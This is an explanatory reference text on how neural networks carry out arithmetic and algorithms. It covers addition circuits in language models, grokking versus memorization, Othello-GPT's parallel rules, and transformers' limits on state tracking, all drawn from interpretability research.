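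Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This is very similar to the two-rule adder at the start of this reference. Like the school method, the model looks up single-digit sums, but it doesn't use the rest of that method on this problem, since neither path carries a 1.

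When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced its answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. The model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from how it learned to add, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it got the answer.

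The model also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one example, it had to fill in the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A table entry can therefore be useful in a wide range of contexts, as long as other parts of the network recognize when a task involves addition.

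These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### One wave or many rules

The two accounts may be describing the same thing at different levels. Suppose the input to a neuron is the wave

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10).

Its value is 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for other digits. If the neuron becomes active only above 0.9, it follows a perfect remainder rule. Suppose the input to another neuron is

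cos(2π(a + b − 95)/100).

With the same threshold, this neuron is active for sums from 88 to 102, which makes it a range rule. It is also active for sums from 188 to 198, but the line on the helix can separate the two ranges. Only 95 satisfies both rules. A researcher who records when the neurons are active would find two heuristics, while one who fits waves to their inputs would find one formula at two frequencies.

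Digit patterns can have the same origin. A neuron that is active when the answer's tens digit is 5 responds to 50–59, 150–159 and so on, which all fall on one arc of the circle with period 100.

Some rules fit the helix less easily. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose answer is divisible by 8, and 8 isn't one of the helix's periods. They accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-J for the helix and from Llama3-8B for the rules, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

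A shared representation doesn't guarantee a shared procedure. Othello-GPT has one representation of the board, but it seems to fill in and read that representation with hundreds of narrow rules. GPT-J could produce and read its helix in the same way. The answer depends on how layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. GPT-J has a general algorithm for the range it covers if these layers apply the same formula to every pair of numbers, but a bag of heuristics if they piece the result together from many local approximations. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

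Neither account includes an explicit carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats the carry as essential to addition and therefore questions whether models really rely on the known circuits. This objection isn't very convincing for two-digit numbers, because adding angles gives 95 without a carry. It is more serious for longer numbers, which a model writes in several pieces. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that a model's activity forms groups according to the digit it is about to write. The incoming carry further divides the activity within each group, and errors are common when the activity falls between groups.

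*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication also represents the carry explicitly when the numbers are in a suitable format. The paper argues that this is compatible with findings that large models use heuristics, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

### Symbols, words and code

A model with separate rules for each way of writing a sum would have a much narrower bag of heuristics than the one Nikankin and colleagues described. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, have such separate rules. They gave the models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended on the format. On multiplication, the largest model got 75.4% right with symbols,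 96.9% with code and 65.3% with words.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, once for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of these layers preserved nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction, while removing the shared neurons caused a rapid decline. The experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so those parts could still process each format differently.

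Then they took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those on multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

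Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from separate circuits. The transfer experiment is weaker evidence for this than its percentages make it seem. The copied activity came from layers in which the answer gradually becomes readable, so copying it may have delivered the finished answer. The experiment does show that the neurons' activity has the same effect in both formats, but the failed run could have gone wrong in many ways before those layers.

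The rule labels were also less stable across formats than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the largest model had exactly the same set of rules in all three formats (53.9% for addition), though the sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. The differences could mean that a neuron's role changes somewhat with the format, or that labels such as "range" and "remainder" only roughly describe a more continuous pattern. The second explanation would fit the helix account well.

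### Written steps

In all of these studies, the model answers immediately, with a single pass through its layers for each token of the answer. Current models usually write out intermediate results first or pass the calculation to a tool such as a calculator. With a calculator, the network only has to set up the problem and use the result.

Writing out the steps changes what the network has to compute. Once a model has written that 6 + 9 = 15 and that it carries the 1, attention heads can read the carry from the text when the model adds the tens. Each step needs only a small sum, and the text records which steps are done. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) calls this reuse of written results the "scratchpad effect". A model that adds 36 and 59 by two rough rules when it answers immediately could therefore use the school method when it writes out the steps.

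Claude described carrying the 1 after it had answered 95, so the description could not have contributed to that answer. If it had written the same words before the answer, they could have been part of the calculation, but researchers would have to test whether the model used them.

Kudo and colleagues (2026) argued that a language model does not work out intermediate values while reading a problem and then write them down. In their problems, the answer depends on an intermediate value. Before the model began to write its steps, their probes could read this value only 50.5% of the time and the answer 17.9% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% within the written steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examined the study and obtained somewhat higher figures before writing, 64% and 32%, but found no good evidence that the model had the intermediate value ready or used an early version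 of it. Instead, the model computed the value from the numbers in the problem as it wrote, although one of the tests was inconclusive at the positions examined.

Models can also compute some intermediate results without writing them. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4,401 problems with more than one operation. In 63.6% of them, the intermediate result appeared as the top-ranked token somewhere in layers 16 to 27, always after an MLP layer.

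Language models may use the same mechanism for small sums within written steps as for sums they answer directly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used simple probes on Gemma 2 2B IT, a small model from Google, to read both the result the model was about to give and the correct result. The approach carried over from isolated sums to additions within written solutions. This suggests that the two cases share a representation, though the model may not use it.

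Writing out steps also doesn't force a model to follow them one by one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models use their written text as external memory but still run several processes in parallel, including shortcuts. So even when a model writes a carry correctly, the next digit may come partly from another process.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looks for the school method in the text a model writes. It distinguishes passages where the model uses a carry directly from pairs of passages where the model computes a carry in one and uses it in the other. According to the paper, no earlier work had established that a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out long solutions) follows a conventional algorithm, and carries remain difficult even for the most advanced ones.

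## Whether more data and training turn tables into algorithms

The network that learned addition modulo 113 began by memorizing its training sums and ended with a general algorithm. One view is that networks normally learn this way, moving from memorization to general algorithms if they have enough data and training. The other view is that networks will always memorize some things, because much of what they have to learn follows no rule. Both views have good evidence, mostly from different kinds of task.

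### Why a general circuit can win

A table that gets every training example right seems to leave training with nothing to improve. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the network changes anyway. Even when every answer is right, the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score moves further ahead of the others. Larger weights widen this lead, but weight decay penalizes them. Training therefore reduces the total

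loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α is the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. A network that contains both a table and a general circuit can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

A table's efficiency depends on how many examples it holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a table needs one unit of squared weight per training example to score the right answers well above the wrong ones, while a general circuit needs 1,000 units in total. With 500 examples, the table needs half as much squared weight as the general circuit. With 3,830 examples, the number in the main modular-addition experiment, it needs almost four times as much. The two need the same amount at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay doesn't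 change this size, because α multiplies both amounts.

Accuracy jumps late only if the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the table. Otherwise, the network would get held-out examples right from the start, however efficient the circuit was. Varma and colleagues don't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

To test the claim about weight size, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Some got random labels, which they could only memorize, and others got enough data to use the general method almost exclusively. To produce a given score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general ones did not. But results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the general ones.

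### Going back to the table

If the balance depends on the amount of data, a network should also be able to switch from an algorithm back to a table when data is removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums and then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The networks had replaced a method that worked for every sum with a table, even though they had seen no new or conflicting examples. As predicted, the threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, and the pattern also appeared on other tasks.

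Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues did 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums and found at least six that settled at middling accuracy on held-out sums, long after they had mastered the training set. One reached 83%. This "semi-grokking" is rare, and it is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking because it is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it.

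Many of the other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. Nanda and colleagues had earlier trained networks on 20% of the pairs, about 2,550 sums, and these networks never got past memorization in 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size below 1,500 sums, so those networks may have had enough data but too little training.

Varma and colleagues note that if a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small for training to favour a general circuit over memorization. That could explain a result in *Too Big to Think* (2025), in which a small transformer reached about 98% accuracy on the additions and subtractions it was trained on but 0% on a held-out combination of 5 and 7, and much longer training didn't help.

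The efficiency account is also incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to favour efficient circuits too, though more weakly than weight decay does. They expect less abrupt changes in realistic tasks, where many circuits fall somewhere between a pure table and a general method.

### How much a weight can hold

A network can also stop memorizing because it runs out of capacity. To measure this, researchers have to separate what a model has memorized from what it could have worked out. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized it in training or calculated it.

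*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by comparing a trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of data. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, the answer doesn't count as memorized.

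To measure total capacity, the researchers trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. As the researchers added sequences, the amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, and the researchers give about 3.6 as their summary figure.

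This figure depends on the setting. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about two bits per weight for facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used a similar method on small transformers for modular arithmetic and found only 0.785 bits per weight. At 0.785, the modular-addition network had room for about two copies of its full table rather than nine.

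Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text with duplicates removed. The models memorized small datasets completely. Performance on new text worsened as the data approached the models' capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

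These results show that a current language model cannot be a table of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. This is compatible with Llama 3.1 70B having memorized all of *1984*, because a model can use its capacity unevenly and real training data contain many repeated texts.

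### Generalizing with room to spare

Limited capacity can't be the only reason networks generalize. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number, using half of the possible pairs. For the prime 113, storing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate fits into about 55,000 weights. Models somewhat larger than this could have memorized all the training answers first, but they got the held-out pairs right without delay. Only considerably larger models showed grokking.

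Song and Ye attribute this to the relative speed of memorizing and learning the general method. For each model size, they measured how long the model took to learn the division task and how long it took to memorize an equivalent set of random answers. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorize random answers that fill half its capacity, but about 37 if they fill a tenth. Large models therefore memorize the answers before they find the general method, while small models find the method first.

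Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller. The formulas also implied that no model size would consistently show grokking for primes above about 168, which give larger datasets. This was roughly right, since a few sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

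So networks seem to develop whichever mechanism they can learn fastest, then keep the most efficient one. A table is a common but not necessary early stage in these tasks.

### A shortcut that more data can strengthen

The efficiency argument applies to tables, which must grow as data accumulate. A narrow rule may stay the same size however many examples it covers, so more data of the same kind does not make weight decay any more likely to remove it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which training can even strengthen such a rule.

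A graph here is a set of points, some of which are linked. The task is to decide whether a path connects each pair of points. One general method starts with a grid of numbers, A, that has a 1 for each linked pair and for each point paired with itself, and a 0 everywhere else. In the kth power of A, written Aᵏ, the entry for two points is above zero exactly when a path of at most k links connects them.

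Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can carry out this method for paths of up to 3ᴸ links, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Two layers reach 9 links and three layers reach 27. A graph is within the model's capacity if its diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between connected points, is at most 3ᴸ. Capacity in this study refers to path length, not stored bits. They also proved that, if the weights can't be negative, the model must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. In their experiments, models with two and three layers were reliable up to the 3ᴸ limit but not beyond it.

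A cruder rule predicts that two points are connected if both have many links. This often works on random graphs, but it fails on two separate clusters whose points all have many links. Suppose a two-layer model trains on a graph in which the shortest path between two points has 10 links. The general method can't find that path, so the model can reduce its error only by strengthening the cruder rule. Training on graphs with unconnected parts weakens the rule, because it predicts connections between those parts that don't exist. The mix of training graphs determines which effect is larger.

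Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points scored almost perfectly on new random graphs. They scored almost zero on two separate chains of ten points each, although the longest path has only 9 links. Adding layers didn't solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with diameters above 9 from training, the same kind of transformer succeeded on the chains. The simplified model tolerated a small share of training graphs beyond its capacity with little harm. When it was trained only on graphs well below its capacity, it failed on longer paths.

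The researchers could choose the right graphs because they knew the algorithm and its limit. Nobody can sort a language model's training text this way, because nobody knows which algorithms the model should learn or what each one's limit would be.

### Late generalization in a language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They used ten saved versions from its training and counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They matched groups of these texts with similar test questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, and the delay was longer for harder material.

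In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. After the loss levelled off, the model increasingly sent different texts along similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes correlated strongly with test accuracy (0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value), though the correlations were calculated from at most ten versions of the model.

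The changing routes are evidence that a model can reorganize its computation while its loss barely changes. The comparison with grokking is weaker. OLMoE saw most texts only about once, and its loss could be low on texts it had not reached yet. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that this low loss might have been called generalization in earlier work. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, so a jump at that time partly results from the grouping. Unlike the modular-addition experiments, the study doesn't show an algorithm replacing a table.

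### Larger models memorize more

Larger models memorized more of their training text in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026), which tested 20 models from six families with public training data. The researchers gave each model 32 tokens from a training text and checked whether it produced exactly the next 32. Within each family, the share of texts continued exactly rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. If memorization were only an early stage, one might expect the largest and best-trained models to do less of it.

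More data, by contrast, reduced the share of training texts that models memorized. OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which had trained on less data. Because OLMo 3's training set was larger, it may still have memorized more text in total. Much of what the models reproduced was code and other highly regular text, some of which a model could complete without having seen it. But larger models reproduced proportionally more ordinary prose, which made up 5.5% of the total for the Pythia model with 1 billion weights and 8.6% for the one with 12 billion.

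Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained repeatedly on the same documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion weights had memorized less than 1% of them, while two models with 70 billion weights had memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion weights could already recite over 10% of a comparison set before the experiment began. It then memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-weight models, possibly because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for its size. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that models needed fewer exposures as they grew from 1 to 8 billion weights.

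Training settings can reverse the apparent effect of model size on memorization. In one comparison in *TRAP* (2026), a model with 1 billion weights seemed to memorize less than one with 70 million, but the larger model used a learning rate ten times lower, so each training step changed its weights less. When models of all sizes used the same settings, the main difference was that larger models memorized faster.

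Memorized texts may also become harder to tell apart from other training data as models grow. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models fit all their training data more closely, so their average loss approached the loss on memorized passages.

### Rare cases and rare facts

A good reason for this memorization to last is that a system may have to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible on new ones, as Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He counts an example's label as memorized if the system gets it right after training on it but probably wouldn't if that example were left out.

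Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains a single picture of an unusual species. The species may never come up again, or it may be just common enough to appear in future photographs, and one picture isn't enough to tell which. A system that ignores all such pictures will fail on the species that do reappear, so the best policy is to memorize them all, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

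Each rare case matters little, but there can be many of them. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 kinds of item, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, even the best possible system is wrong about 15% of the time, and one that doesn't learn these single examples is wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

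The argument assumes that the rest of the data don't reveal the rare labels. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, notes it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. But the assumption is close to true by definition for arbitrary facts.

A model of any size has to store such facts, as with the athletes' sports, because it cannot work them out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how recall depends on model size with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many about the year an institution was founded. Across 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Part of that fit comes from the choice of questions, because Li dropped any question that a stronger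 reference model missed and a weaker one got right. The comparison over time is more informative. Newer models showed no clear improvement on these facts over older models of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning tests.

Stored cases can also help with new problems. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine rare examples it has memorized, much as a language model can combine the stored facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If a network discarded its stored facts in favour of general methods, those methods would have less to work on.

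Developers can, however, move some of the facts out of the main model and into a separate bank of weights, which must still store them. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained small language models together with a large bank for rare knowledge. For each document, the model fetches only a small part of the bank. A model with 160 million weights that fetched another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size, and the gains were largest for rare knowledge.

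## Whether many rules working in parallel amount to an algorithm

A bag of heuristics and a general algorithm may sometimes be descriptions of the same mechanism in a network at different levels of detail. For example, a program that lists the legal moves in Othello can be a short loop that goes through every empty square and checks each of the eight directions for discs that a move there would capture. When a computer runs this program, its processor makes a long series of small checks, such as whether B4 holds an opposing disc and C4 holds one of the player's own.

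Suppose an engineer builds a machine that makes all the checks at once. Each check needs its own piece of hardware, and the checks no longer happen in an order that would reveal the loop. Someone who opened the machine without having seen the program would find about a thousand local rules, each concerned with a few squares. Researchers found something similar in Othello-GPT. A transformer layer also works in parallel, so perhaps an algorithm inside one simply looks like a large set of local rules.

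### An adder made of small rules

Addition shows that this can happen. In 2,647 + 7,358 = 10,005, the school method carries a 1 out of the units, which produces a carry out of the tens, and so on. Each column after the units can be finished only once the column to its right is done.

A parallel adder avoids the wait by first classifying all the columns at once. A column makes a carry if its digits add up to ten or more, and it passes on an incoming carry if they add up to exactly nine. Counting columns from the right, there is a carry out of column 4 if any of these rules applies:

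- Column 4 makes a carry.
- Column 3 makes a carry and column 4 passes it on.
- Column 2 makes a carry and columns 3 and 4 pass it on.
- Column 1 makes a carry and columns 2, 3 and 4 pass it on.

Only the last rule applies here. Six more rules of the same kind determine the carries out of the other three columns. Each column then adds its two digits and any incoming carry, and keeps the last digit of the sum. Adding two 20-digit numbers requires 210 carry rules instead of ten, but the adder still takes the same few steps. Engineers call this design a carry-lookahead adder.

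None of the carry rules looks much like addition, and some of them rarely matter. If a researcher switched off the last rule in the list, the adder would fail only when the units column produces a carry and the other three columns all pass it on. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 produce a carry and 10 pass one on, so this happens in 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.045% of sums. Yet the complete adder gets all 100 million sums of two numbers below 10,000 right. Finding parts that each matter for few inputs therefore doesn't show that a network lacks an algorithm.

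### One description for every length

The four-digit adder can't accept a fifth digit, while the school method works for numbers of any length. Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large and how deep circuits must be, connects the two through families of circuits. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, not a part of a neural network. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed size, so handling every size requires a family with one circuit per size.

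*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) explains why a family of circuits isn't necessarily an algorithm. If the circuits can be completely different, they can store answers that no algorithm could compute. For example, one could number all computer programs and let circuit n output 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit only has to store one bit, so the family exists, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

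Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be uniform, which means a single program can write out the circuit for any size. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, this program's working memory can grow only with the logarithm of the size. The adders meet the requirement because the same instruction generates all the carry rules, whether the numbers have four digits or 20: for every column i, and every column j from 1 to i, write the rule "column j makes a carry and all columns after it, up to i, pass it on".

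This suggests that many local rules in a neural network amount to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. Memorized facts about which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays don't meet this criterion, because the facts are arbitrary. The modular-addition network does much better, since five frequencies determine where all 113 numbers lie on its circles.

Besides having a short common description, the rules should stay manageable in number as inputs get longer. Without this second condition, a complete table of sums would also qualify, because a short program can write it out. The table for two n-digit numbers has 10²ⁿ entries, which is 10,000 for two digits and 100 million for four, while the adder needs only n(n + 1)/2 carry rules. Circuit complexity usually requires that a circuit's size grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, which excludes the table.

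Strictly speaking, uniformity applies only to an infinite family of circuits, whereas a trained network is a single finite object that can always be described by listing its weights. For a network, the criterion is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much shorter the common description is than the list of rules. These lengths are difficult to measure.

### Othello's rules as the output of a loop

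In Othello, a loop over squares, directions and line lengths generates all 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. If a network had an exact detector for each pattern, it would contain a parallel version of the loop.

Othello-GPT could still be using an algorithm even though it stores separate rules for different squares. Checking many places at once requires many copies of a rule, and the adder also has separate gates for each column. The transformer's design does little to help squares share rules. It applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but A4 and A5 are different tokens, so a rule about A4 doesn't automatically apply to A5.

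Whether many parallel rules amount to an algorithm depends partly on whether they are matching copies of a common rule. If the neuron that updates the board as if A4 had captured discs down its column came from a common rule, similar neurons should exist for the other squares along that edge, with the same conditions and effects. The Othello studies mostly matched rules to neurons one at a time, which doesn't test this.

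The criterion may also give different results for the network's two stages. For finding legal moves, the ideal rules follow from one loop, and many of the detectors are very close to them. Working out the colours of the discs looks less tidy, because the A4 rule is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network correct it. A complete description would have to include these corrections as well as the rule, so a short common description is less likely.

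### What a fixed number of layers allows

It may be unfair to expect Othello-GPT to use the obvious algorithm, which updates a board after each move. A transformer can't send a finished board back to its first layer within the same pass, so with one update per layer, its eight layers could make only eight of the updates needed for a 60-move game.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what a transformer can do instead. They considered machines with a finite number of states that follow a rule of the form

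qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the latest input and δ is the update rule. A light switch, for example, has two states, and each input either flips it or leaves it alone. In column addition, the state is the carry, and each column sets it to 1, sets it to 0 or leaves it unchanged.

Following the rule step by step takes T layers for T inputs. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. The name is a little misleading, because these shortcuts give exactly the same answers as the step-by-step method. The parallel adder is also a shortcut by this definition.

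They proved that a transformer can simulate any such machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T. The transformer combines updates instead of computing each state in turn. Suppose three cups stand in a row, and somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. One layer can combine the first two swaps, which together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1 and the cup in 3 to 2. The same layer can also combine the last two swaps, which move 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The next layer combines these two results, which together return every cup to where it started. Each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so six layers are enough for 64 swaps and seven for 128.

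Some machines need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. For the light switch, an attention head can measure how many of the inputs were flips, and the MLP layer can compute whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for every machine that breaks down into counters of this kind and simple memory units, though their construction may use a different network for each input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, a single transformer can handle these machines at every input length.

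Other machines seem to need more layers as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a uniform family of fixed-depth circuits can compute, where each gate tests whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits can't follow five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that tracking a chessboard is just as hard if the record gives only the start and target square of each move.

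These limits apply to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may still solve short instances of the same problems. An Othello game is short enough that six layers could cover all its moves if each layer doubled the number of moves covered. However, Liu and colleagues' general construction needs a residual stream whose width grows with the number of states. An Othello board could have up to 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ states, so the construction is impractical for Othello. A cleverer exact method might fit into Othello-GPT's eight layers, but their theorem doesn't provide one. If no exact method fits, rules that are usually correct may be close to the best the model could have learned, and finding them tells us little about whether training tends to produce heuristics rather than algorithms.

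The limits also apply only to a single pass. A model that writes down the board after each move can read it back before the next, so it can use the step-by-step method. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the state this way and to attend mainly to recent tokens. These transformers learned the step-by-step method and remained accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

### The shortcuts that training finds

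Training may not find a shortcut even if one exists. Liu and colleagues tested this with 19 machines and sequences of 100 inputs, using transformers with one to 16 layers. With two possible inputs at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ sequences, and the networks were trained on at most a million, so they couldn't succeed by storing whole sequences. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences, but training was unstable and many runs did worse. The more complicated machines needed more layers, as expected from the theory.

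The researchers didn't establish which method most of these networks had learned. One exception was a network trained on a task about a walker on a line with a wall at each end, who stays put when a move would run into a wall. They had proved that a two-layer network is enough for this task by constructing one that finds when the walker was last at a wall. In the trained network, some attention heads picked out when the walker was at the left or right wall.

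The light-switch networks were perfectly accurate only on flip totals that were common in training, and their accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of flips. If each of 100 inputs has an even chance of being a flip, the total is nearly always between 35 and 65. An ordinary MLP layer has no general way to tell odd from even numbers, so it has to memorize the answer for each total. These results are consistent with a network that learned a general counting step followed by a small, incomplete table of answers.

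In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, mostly a Pythia model with 160 million weights, to follow three or five objects through 100 reshufflings. To examine the mechanism more closely, they changed the first reshuffling and then restored the original activity, layer by layer, over increasingly long stretches of the sequence. A step-by-step method, a method of fixed depth and the doubling method should each produce a different pattern.

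The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some appeared to use the doubling method. In these models, the early part of the sequence that no longer affected the answer grew roughly exponentially with each layer, and probes could read the final arrangement for longer and longer sequences.

Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This excludes half of the arrangements, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. Attention heads in the early layers attended almost exclusively to reshufflings made up of an odd number of swaps. The models then seemed to find the rest of the answer by doubling. Like the last-digit rule for addition, the odd-or-even rule is always right but leaves several candidates.

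The models that used only doubling generally worked on longer sequences than the mixed ones, although the accuracy of both kinds dropped sharply beyond a certain length. In the mixed models, the odd-or-even part stayed correct on longer sequences than the complete answer did. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the second stage relies on heuristics or memorization. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Pythia models usually learned pure doubling if they had already trained on ordinary text and the mixed method if they hadn't, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly.

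They found no evidence that the models use the step-by-step method. They also found none for a fixed-depth method, even with three objects, where such a method exists. They warn that a model using a given method must show the matching patterns, but that the patterns don't prove it uses that method. Doubling describes how the models group the reshufflings but doesn't specify how they combine any two. With five objects there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of reshufflings, so a model could look up each combination in a table, as in school addition.

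Later results are less encouraging for transformers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained transformers and recurrent networks, each with 275 million weights, on sequences of 8 to 256 changes to a set of variables. When the changes included swaps, the recurrent networks, which pass a state from one token to the next, fully learned the task at those lengths, but the transformers didn't. The paper also tested four current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They did well when each change gave a variable a new value, but once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, they fell to chance on swaps and on changes that added to a variable's old value. The paper describes these as reasoning models, which can write out steps, so the depth of a single pass probably doesn't fully explain their failures.

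### Rules that are always right and rules that are usually right

The adder is a good example of local rules forming an algorithm. Every rule in it is correct whenever it applies, so no other rule has to overrule it. In Othello-GPT, however, later layers have to correct the A4 rule, and errors remain when such corrections fail. Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, whereas a parallel version of the loop would never make an illegal move.

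It would be wrong to treat any error as proof of heuristics, however.

Training sets weights only approximately, so a network can carry out an exact method with slight errors. The networks Liu and colleagues trained also made a few mistakes on tasks that have exact solutions.

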